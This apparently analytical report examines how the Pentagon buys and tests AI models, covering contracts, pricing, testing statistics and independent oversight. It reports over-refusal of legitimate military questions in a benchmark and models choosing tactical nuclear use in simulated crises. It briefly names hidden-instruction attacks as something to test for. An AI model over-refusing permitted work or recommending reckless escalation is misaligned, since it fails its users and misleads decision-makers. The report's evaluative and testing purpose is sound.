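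"Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?" found that 16.5% of a year's federal contract spending fell in the last month and 8.7% in the last week, which was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. Federal information technology projects from that final week also received substantially lower quality ratings.

The study is old, covers the whole federal government, and predates the kind of AI now on sale. It also doesn't establish why the late projects did worse. Officials may have written poor contracts because they were in a hurry, or saved their least promising projects for last. Either possibility is a reason for a buyer to look harder at a proposal in late September.

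The Pentagon's 2026 financial year ended on 30 September. Money that Congress provides for a single year generally expires when that year ends, but procurement and research money can last for several years. Officials paying for an AI subscription with one-year money therefore face a much stricter deadline than those funding a research prototype.

Congress can increase the pressure to sign before the deadline. A temporary funding law, signed on 2 September, kept federal agencies running until 11 December without giving the Pentagon a full-year budget. Such laws generally limit the start of new programmes. The weapons maker Anduril could not begin work on an Air Force production contract until Congress supplied the new year's procurement money. An official who expects such a delay has a sensible reason to sign in September, even if the test results would be ready in October. Letting agencies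 roll unused funds over into the next year would remove the reason to rush, and Liebman and Mahoney also analysed what agencies would gain from this. Without that change, an office can still ask whether it would sign the same contract, on the same terms, a month later.

### What the contract is worth to the seller

Each of the four Pentagon awards of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. If Anthropic had received the full amount over two years, it would have earned $100 million a year, about 1% of its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at the end of 2025. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that the run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026, which makes the award's annual value at most 0.12% of it.

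Even these percentages overstate the award's value, because a ceiling is the most a company can receive under a contract, and it may receive much less. OpenAI's contract began with a commitment of less than 1% of its maximum. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said of his company's Army agreement, which has a ceiling of $20 billion, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle." Anthropic told investors that all its government contracts together brought in less than 1% of annual revenue, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported.

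Companies want military work partly because it can lead to later orders. Palantir's Army agreement of July 2025 promised no particular sum, but it combined 75 contracts into one framework through which any part of the Pentagon can buy. Palantir reported $809 million in US government revenue for the three months to June 2026, up 90% from a year earlier. Three days after the Army announced its agreement with Anduril, the company got its first order, for $87.7 million. A company that sells AI models may hope that a small prototype contract will also lead to larger orders, but Palantir sells the software around the model, which is harder to replace than the model itself.

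Experience is another, because staff who have worked on classified systems know what analysts need and how accreditation works, which competitors without that access cannot easily learn. The memo also claims that the department has operational data from two decades of war that no other military has, and orders it to open up its data for "AI exploitation". The memo limits access to cleared users with a valid purpose, and does not promise that a supplier may train its commercial models on the data. Still, even learning what kinds of data exist could help a company design its next product.

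The government's goodwill is probably worth more than either. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports Anthropic's claim that the supply-chain risk designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. Anthropic was suing over the designation, and no court has awarded damages. But even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon award.

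Other parts of the government can do as much harm. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic cited both episodes in its prospectus and warned that the government's view of it could affect its dealings with commercial customers and partners. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus listed the Pentagon as a risk, along with extinction and Amodei's reputation. SpaceX had warned more narrowly in its own filing that it could lose existing and new business if its relations with US agencies worsened.

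A defence ministry should not assume that a seller gives a small contract little attention. The company may accept a loss on it, promise a delivery date that its engineers doubt, or agree to terms in a hurry, as OpenAI did in February 2026. A company can also refuse, as Anthropic did with even more at stake.

### Investors, staff and the public

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first frontier model developer to list. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

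Investors who pay such prices expect a lot of growth, and the company needs that growth to pay its bills. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) put the company's contractual payment commitments, almost all for computing, at about $901 billion, of which about $71 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at that date, before the proceeds of the listing. Revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, yet the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Goldman Sachs does not expect it to generate cash over a full year until 2030.

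$100 million a year from the Pentagon would cover about half a day of the payments due. Investors therefore have little reason to press Anthropic for defence revenue, but a much better reason to press it to avoid another fight with the government. Two of the largest shareholders, Amazon with nearly 15% and Google with around 13%, also sell to the Pentagon, so they may not want a company they partly own to be in conflict with their customer. But they also compete with Anthropic, so they could equally gain if it stays out of defence work.

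The listing is some evidence that the dispute did not bother investors much, since they bought the shares less than two months after the appeals court upheld the designation and paid more than the company had first asked. Revenue growth on this scale may have outweighed any objections they had, so investors might be less forgiving if a company that grew more slowly made the same refusal. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its managers must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally allows them to turn down a profitable contract but does not oblige them to.

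OpenAI faces similar pressure before any listing, which could come in 2027. Two people told Reuters in October that it was hurrying to raise money from investors before Anthropic's listing, and it had cut the price of its cheaper models. Announcing a new government customer is useful to a company in that position.

Employees have sometimes pushed in the opposite direction. Google's engineers did so over Project Maven, and OpenAI's staff had the chance to in the company's listening sessions. Protest matters because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work with a competitor. Anthropic's prospectus lists employees among the people who could think less of the company after a clash with the government.

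The listing may change how staff behave, though it is hard to say in which direction. It was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. People with that much money can afford to resign over a military contract, but they also own shares that could fall if the company quarrels with the US government.

A staff revolt at an AI company is a supply problem for the military that buys from it. The Pentagon had to continue Maven without Google. If a defence ministry rushes a company into a deal despite its employees' objections, the company may withdraw later, when people depend on the product. The wider public has less direct leverage. The outcry over Grok in January 2026, which was about fake images rather than military use, did not stop the Pentagon from adopting the product. Public anger is more likely to influence a company through its other customers, who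 are worth far more to it than any defence ministry.

### From $1 to a metered bill

AI companies can also create urgency with prices. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, or $1 per user according to Business Today. The offer was due to expire on 31 October 2026. On 27 October, Anthropic announced a replacement that charges agencies for what they use, at a 40% discount. The new deal also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments, but it does not settle the dispute with the Pentagon.

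Under the new deal, agencies pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A question about leave policy uses few tokens, but an agent that works through a large body of code for hours can use a great many. The bill therefore depends on how staff use the tool, which the agency may not know when it signs.

Anthropic estimates that the deal could save the US government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the discount, the arithmetic is simple:

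- $1 billion is 40% of the list price, so the list price of the expected usage is $2.5 billion.
- The government pays the other 60%, or $1.5 billion.

A claim about savings is then also a forecast of sales. Business Today does not give the period the estimate covers. Over one year, $1.5 billion would be nearly 2% of Anthropic's October run rate, about double the share the company says it now gets from all government contracts. Either Anthropic expects government usage to grow a lot, the estimate covers several years, or it includes other savings, such as staff time.

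Anthropic says that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies rose about twentyfold in a year, even at the old price. If an agency pays 60% of the list price, its bill exceeds the full-price cost of its original usage once usage rises by more than two-thirds. At twenty times the original usage, the bill is twelve times that cost.

The low introductory price let agencies try the product at almost no cost and see whether staff liked it. The new deal has no minimum spend, so an agency that finds the tool useless can stop using it. The company took the risk of supplying expensive computing for a token sum. But an agency decides whether to adopt the tool when it costs almost nothing, and has to find the money later, when staff have built their work around it and giving it up would be disruptive.

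Before a trial starts, an agency can ask what the tool will cost once the introductory offer ends. During the trial, it can measure how many tokens a typical team uses, multiply by the number of teams that will eventually have access, and work out the total cost at the later price. If it would not want the tool at that cost, it has no reason to rush to adopt it before the offer ends.

### A model of a race

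The fear behind many of these pressures is that someone less careful will get there first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of that fear. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
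- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, for enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also runs the extra risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).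 If that fraction is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1 are both completely safe, each has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that works, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time, which makes the race worth 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, to that team. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. A team that then cut its safety to 0.4 would reduce the race's value to itself from 0.25 to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, there is a 50% chance of disaster, and the race is worth half as much to each as if both had stayed safe.

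The chance of disaster rises to 80% with five teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. Surprisingly, information can increase the risk. If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster is 67%, because the leader can see when its rival is close behind and cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Hegseth's memo resembles the high-enmity case. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster will rationally accept a large risk of disaster to prevent it, even if they value safety for its own sake. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be for a rival to get a given system first. It may be very bad if the system could decide a war, but it is hard to see why it would matter much for software that summarises handbooks.

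In the race model, a larger lead also allows more safety. When capabilities are public, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is far enough ahead can be completely safe. Hegseth wrote that the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries. If the lead is as large as he implies, then under this model it is a reason to spend more time on precautions.

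Armstrong and colleagues note several simplifications in their model. Every team feels the same enmity toward every other, capabilities are either known exactly or not at all, and the teams settle at once on their final choices without reacting to each other over time. Other differences between the model and the real world matter more for procurement. The modelled race happens once and has one winner, while the Pentagon buys from several companies, and a supplier that loses this month can sell a better system the next. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but testing can also improve a product, and soldiers may refuse to rely on a tool that often fails. The teams in the model also cannot make binding agreements, and no outsider can inspect them.

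The race model also leaves out the customer. In a real purchase, the defence ministry decides what counts as winning. The Pentagon made delivery within 30 days a primary criterion, which raised the reward for finishing first. A company that skips a week of checks to meet that deadline is responding to its customer as much as to its rivals. The Pentagon could change that by giving low error rates in its own tests as much weight as speed, because a supplier that cut its checks too far would then lose the sale.

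## Testing the system before relying on it

Low error rates can only help a supplier win a sale if the ministry measures them on work like its own. Developers usually compare models on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. A model may have seen those questions in training, and they rarely involve a ministry's own reports, abbreviations or rules. A defence buyer also needs to find out:

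- how often the model is right on the ministry's own data, including contradictory and out-of-date documents
- whether its answer stays the same when someone rewords the question, or simply asks it again
- how often it refuses legitimate requests, such as a medic's question about nerve agents
- how often it complies with illegitimate ones, such as an order to compile files on peaceful protesters
- what it does under deliberate attack, for example when an enemy plants a document with hidden instructions for any model that reads it.

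A model that does whatever anyone asks will score well on a test that counts only refusals of legitimate requests, so the buyer also has to measure how often the model complies with requests it should refuse.

### From defining the task to retesting

A ministry that wants a model to summarise the night's intelligence reports for a duty officer should first define which reports the model will read, how much time the officer has to check the summary, and which decisions depend on it. It should also specify the exact product. One US official told Vincent that with a private Claude subscription at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where they could not connect the model to their inbox. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that testing the commercial product may reveal little about the version staff will get.

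The ministry then decides which failures matter and how often it can accept them. A clumsy sentence in a summary is harmless, but omitting an attack warning could kill people. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, so a model that gets 99% of summaries right but fails mainly on attack warnings is worse than one that gets 97% right and makes only trivial mistakes. The ministry should write down its limits before it sees any results, because an office in a hurry will be tempted to accept whatever score its favourite product achieved.

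Next, the military builds a test set and hides it from the supplier. To test summaries, it could use several hundred old reports, each with a list of the facts that experienced officers agree a summary must contain. If the supplier saw the reports, it could train its model on them, deliberately or not, and the score would be too high. The test therefore has to run on machines where the supplier cannot read the questions. The set also needs reworded questions, reports with planted instructions, and unlawful requests that a military lawyer has reviewed.

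Writing good questions takes a lot of work. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked each answer against the source text. The team split the drafting equally among the three because a model may score higher on questions it wrote. A ministry can avoid this problem by having its own officers write the questions, though it will probably get fewer of them.

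The fourth step is to compare the model with current practice. Officers summarise some of the same reports without it, and other officers mark all the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. Without this comparison, the ministry cannot tell whether a model that misses 3% of warnings is safer than its officers, who might miss 5% or 1%. The ministry should also test officers and the model working together, as they will in practice, because people may trust a fluent summary too much.

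Finally, the ministry repeats the test after every update. Because each update is a new model, a good score for the old version is only weak evidence about the new one. The ministry should save some unused hidden questions for each retest, in case earlier ones have leaked.

### How many clean trials are enough

A model that makes no serious mistake in 100 trials may still make one in the next 100. The ministry can work out how high the failure rate could be despite a clean record. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

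- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A system that passes 100 trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the ministry needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the ministry needs about 4,700 trials to show the same thing.

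| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials a day over 30 days | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 47,000 |

If the model changes every 30 days, as Hegseth's target for new releases could require, the ministry would have to run 100 trials a day to complete 3,000, and it would finish only when the next model was due. To use the model it had tested before the next one arrived, it would have to run all the trials in the first few days.

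Testers can put 3,000 questions to a model in an afternoon, but marking the answers takes much longer. An expert who spends ten minutes on each would need 500 hours. Another language model could do the marking, but its mistakes might outnumber the failures it is meant to find. The defence AI company EdgeRunner compared three such judges on a fairly simple sorting task and found that pairs of them agreed on 98.6% to 99.4% of answers. At least one judge is wrong whenever two disagree, so even the closest pair made mistakes on at least 0.6% of answers between them, which is six times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. People would still have to check every answer that a judge marked as a failure and a sample of those it passed.

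The 3/*n* rule also depends on independent trials that resemble real use. Asking 600 questions five times each does not give 3,000 independent trials, because a model that mishandles a question once will often mishandle it again. The rule does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an enemy will look for a wording that works and then use it repeatedly. A clean record on ordinary reports is almost no evidence that the system can resist such attacks. To test for them, the ministry needs skilled people who spend weeks trying to break the system and change their methods as they learn.

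These numbers are a good reason to update critical systems less often than office tools. If a ministry kept the same model in its warning system for six months, it could spend two weeks on 3,000 trials and still use the tested version for most of that time. For a tool that drafts travel forms, 300 trials would probably be plenty.

### The Pentagon's trial with 25 users

The Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude at the start of March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star in May, gives the fullest account and relies on one unnamed senior official. The Pentagon chose 25 "power users" of its AI tools from five regional military commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and possibly others on a platform separate from Maven, to find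 out which models users preferred and which best supported military operations.

The official said early findings showed that the models answered the same prompts differently and that adapting the prompts to each model improved the results. The official also said power users had so far resisted the change less than the Pentagon expected, although some had thought they would prefer Claude. The official would not share scores or interim rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

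Prompts that operators have tuned to Claude put ChatGPT at a disadvantage when the two are compared. A fair trial would give each model prompts suited to it and then test all the models on new tasks.

A trial of 25 people can reveal common problems. If a model fails at one task in ten, the users have a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if each tries only one task. The trial could also show that a model is too slow or keeps refusing ordinary requests.

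A test with 25 users would have much more trouble ranking two good models. If each user picked a favourite, at least 18 would have to agree for the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance to be below 5%. Even a clear favourite among power users might not suit soldiers who seldom use AI, and the most popular model is not necessarily the most accurate. The official did not describe the tests in detail, so it is unclear whether the users knew whose model they were trying. Knowing this could easily have influenced them during a public dispute.

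Rare but serious mistakes are even harder to find. If each user tried 40 tasks, the users together would have only a 63% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, and whoever encountered it would also have to notice it. Errors that come from Maven's own data or its links to other software might not appear on a separate platform.

The Pentagon also did not wait for the final result. When the trial began, it had already given itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and it announced agreements with other suppliers in May, during the trial. According to Michael, about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by September. The trial could help the Pentagon decide which replacement to use for which job, but not whether Claude was better than all of them.

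### Refusals of military questions

Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives, terrorist tactics and other subjects that commercial models avoid. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer such questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner, which builds military models and so benefits if general-purpose models appear to refuse too much. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The researchers wanted realistic, common questions that current models were likely to refuse.

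Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model then assessed whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The answer rates of 31 public models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for China's DeepSeek R1. Among larger models from the Pentagon's four 2025 suppliers, the rates were 47% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 42% for Grok 4, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% for GPT-5.2.

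Small differences in the set-up had large effects. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58% of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 17% with it on. GPT-5.2 answered 16% of the 1,500 variations that other models wrote on the veterans' questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69%. About 13% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were blank, probably because of filters outside the model, which would be fairly easy to remove from a military version.

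Johns and colleagues found far fewer refusals. They tested 21 models, and none refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Both results can be right, because EdgeRunner chose questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed violent wording and asked models to choose between three answers on points of law and ethics. Most of their models were also older or smaller.

Neither figure estimates how often a model will refuse requests in an ordinary office. Suppose that 20 of an office's 1,000 daily requests resemble the veterans' questions, and that the model refuses 95% of those and nothing else. It would refuse only 1.9% of all requests, but if all 20 came from the same bomb-disposal team, it would be useless to that team. A buyer therefore needs a separate refusal rate for each group of users.

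The versions sold to the military may also refuse fewer requests. Axios reported that the ordinary safeguards on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had been lifted for the Pentagon's unclassified systems by February 2026. This is a good reason to run EdgeRunner's kind of test on the delivered version, along with requests that the model ought to refuse. Neither EdgeRunner nor Johns and colleagues measured compliance with unlawful requests, so a model with a perfect score on both tests could still help with a war crime.

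A model that does answer may be wrong. In Johns and colleagues' test, the models' average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models were better at recognising facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing harm to civilians against military advantage. The researchers concluded that using general models for military decisions without extra controls was premature. That is plausible, since even the best models got about one question in 20 wrong, but a comparison with officers answering the same questions would have strengthened the case.

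### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what models recommend when war is possible. Rivera and others (2024) had five models play eight invented countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to war, and a simulation could start peacefully, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over a simulation. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, but later experiments have found similar behaviour in newer ones.

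Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move and announced an intended action, then chose an action that could differ from the announced one. To represent accidents, the software occasionally made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen.

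Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing.

The percentages correspond to 12, 11 and 9 out of 14, if a model's game against itself counts once for each side. With so few games, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) is about 60% to 96% for Claude and 39% to 84% for GPT-5.2, so the models' ranking could easily change in a second tournament. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other details may have contributed. Still, a buyer that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines might have thought it very cautious.

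In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how stable such answers are. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that made the threat seem greater. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

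In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended actual use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. When given each crisis prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in 10% when advising the United States.

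These rates are lower than Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged almost 16 turns. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's deadlines and win conditions, and from opponents that were also escalating. Two of the three models also differed between the studies, so the comparison is weak evidence about any particular product.

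#### Whether games predict real advice

One objection to these tests is that no ministry will use a model in this way. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A multiple-choice test also doesn't let a model ask for more information, consult allies or suggest a private message to the other side, as a real adviser could. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers. The models did so in 19% of crisis responses and usually proposed a combination of the existing options. Models may also treat a simulation as fiction, where a dramatic ending harms no one. In deliberately ambiguous scenarios, two human experts might disagree as often as two runs of the same model, but nobody has collected expert answers to these scenarios.

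Jensen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their questions do not approximate real use, and they do not support letting language models make nuclear decisions. But they reply that models can still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. An officer who asks a model once will not know that asking again could have produced a different recommendation, and this matters even if nobody knows which recommendation was right. The difference between countries could also affect planning. If staff use a model to predict an opponent's moves, its assumptions about North Korea will influence what they prepare for. Those assumptions might be correct, since countries do have different nuclear policies, but the experiment cannot show whether they are.

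The objection is strong enough that nobody should read 86% as the chance that Claude will recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. The experiments are much more useful for showing buyers what to vary in their own tests, such as deadlines, the country the model is advising, and the number of times the same question comes up. They also justify running important questions through planning tools several times and showing the officer all the answers. An alarming result is a reason to test the actual tool more thoroughly, but a reassuring one doesn't prove much, because a model that gives restrained answers in a quiz may behave differently with other instructions, documents and time limits.

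### Who does the testing

The developer, cloud providers and the Pentagon all test a model before soldiers rely on it. Expert users, like the 25 in the 2026 trial, can judge whether it helps with their work. All of these groups may have reasons to want the model in service soon, so an independent tester is valuable.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, tests American weapons in realistic conditions to see whether they work for the people who will use them. By law, no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval, CBS News reported. That rule would not ordinarily stop the Pentagon from subscribing to a language model, because a subscription is not a weapon entering production. The office's expertise could still help, and its approval would matter if a weapon contained a model.

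In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He called many of its functions redundant and thought it delayed getting the best systems to soldiers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The armed services have their own test organisations, so some duplication is likely. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight.

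The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The authorised civilian posts in its table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. CBS News reported 118 civilian employees before the cuts, but it may have counted them differently. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5. The cyber assessment team, whose skills are probably the most relevant to attacks on AI, fell from 10 to 5 and then recovered to 9.

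The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that troops could receive new weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had still given them no analysis to justify the cuts.

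The Pentagon cut its independent testing capacity just before it began buying models that may need a full retest every month, though none of this evidence shows that a particular language model went untested as a result. If the office tested even one of these models, 3,000 trials a month would be a heavy load for its 45 people, who already oversee 173 programmes. The Pentagon could hire specialists for the office, or pay an outside institute that sells no models to run the tests and report the results.

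GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, which an outside research institute currently manages, and more secure workspace for overseeing classified programmes. Both would help in keeping hidden test questions and records of past failures, so that each command did not have to build a test set from scratch. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the department involve testers when it plans a purchase, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of that report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Involving testers in planning is especially important for AI, because a ministry that considers testing only after signing a contract may have no right to see failures, delay an update or keep an older version running.

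## Writing the contract and its permitted uses

A ministry needs to settle its testing rights and the permitted uses of the model before it signs the contract, because the supplier has little reason to grant new rights afterwards. How much the ministry can negotiate depends partly on how it buys the model.

### Four ways to buy

A prototype agreement is the quickest way to buy something new, because most ordinary procurement rules do not apply to it. The Pentagon used such agreements for its four awards of July 2025. Officials can negotiate terms with each company and extend the work later by amendment. Washington Technology reported that the four companies would compete for individual task orders, so some competition remains, but only among those four. If a prototype succeeds and its maker won the first award in a competition, US law lets the Pentagon move to a production contract without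 inviting new bids. The public also learns very little about these agreements. In 2025 it saw only short announcements, and The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the agreements themselves.

The second route is a government-wide price list. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the whole US government, runs one called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA agrees basic terms with each seller once, and agencies then order from the list. Ordering this way is fast and makes sellers easy to compare, but a ministry has less freedom to adapt the terms to a dangerous use because they have to suit every agency.

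In February 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for government AI contracts. The draft would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The law firm Thompson Hine points out that the draft does not define this phrase. The contractor would also be responsible for the conduct of any company whose AI it uses, even if that company never signed anything, so a model developer could not easily preserve its limits on use by selling through a partner. The draft also covers disclosure, security and performance, and Subject to Inquiry (2026) called it one of the most comprehensive attempts so far to regulate federal AI purchases. Mondaq warns sellers that the government could end up owning their customisations. Demanding these rights might leave the government with fewer bidders.

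An enterprise agreement covers many offices. Under the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, for example, an office that needs software can place an order without starting a new procurement. But the office then has less reason to look at competitors, and later orders usually attract less attention than the original agreement.

Finally, a ministry can get a model through an integrator. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, eight months before Anthropic had its own Pentagon agreement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Palantir already had military customers and systems that could hold secret data, which saved a lot of time. But a ministry that buys this way has a contract with the integrator rather than the model's maker. It may not see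 the terms between the two companies, and it cannot easily demand test results from the maker, which has no obligation to it.

The model company's usage policy still applies when the military gets a model through a partner's platform. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon this way in March 2025, with the two restrictions that Anthropic later refused to drop. The court found no sign that the Pentagon objected to them before the dispute. The department's security agency also cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review. Either officials had read the restrictions and did not mind them, or nobody senior had read them.

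Buying from the price list is probably good enough for office software. A ministry that wants a model for intelligence or targeting has a much stronger reason to negotiate directly with its maker and accept the delay, because a standard contract will not cover the most important questions.

### What the 2025 agreements contain

The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and each agreement includes a section on sharing information. The companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models.

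The Pentagon could also give the companies its plans for adopting AI, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and benchmark data for military uses. Engineers who understand a task usually build a better tool for it. But a ministry cannot reuse shared benchmark data in its hidden tests, so the contract should confirm that the supplier has no right to see the test set.

The contract also needs to specify what the company may do with the data it receives. Mondaq advises the parties to decide explicitly whether the supplier may use government data to train or improve its models, and notes that this data can appear in prompts, outputs and logs as well as in files. A promise not to train on the data is not enough, because the company could still store it.

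Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also act out realistic situations with Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises. An exercise could show that officers expect a model to do something its makers know it does badly. It could also become a sales demonstration, so it would be sensible for the ministry to write the scenarios.

The agreements list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems" among the problems that the refined models should address. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI say they have placed on the military. She is right that "autonomous systems" is hard to reconcile with a simple public assurance. But the phrase can also cover an unarmed supply vehicle or a program that detects cyberattacks, so it does not prove that either company agreed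 to build weapons that choose their own targets.

Later amendments added work, but the government redacted the descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which places company engineers with military commands, also contains a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI oversees the Pentagon's use of the model, the Pentagon oversees OpenAI, or both.

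The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence against either company, because OpenAI's section is in its agreement for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' equivalent agreements.

### "Any lawful use" or named prohibitions

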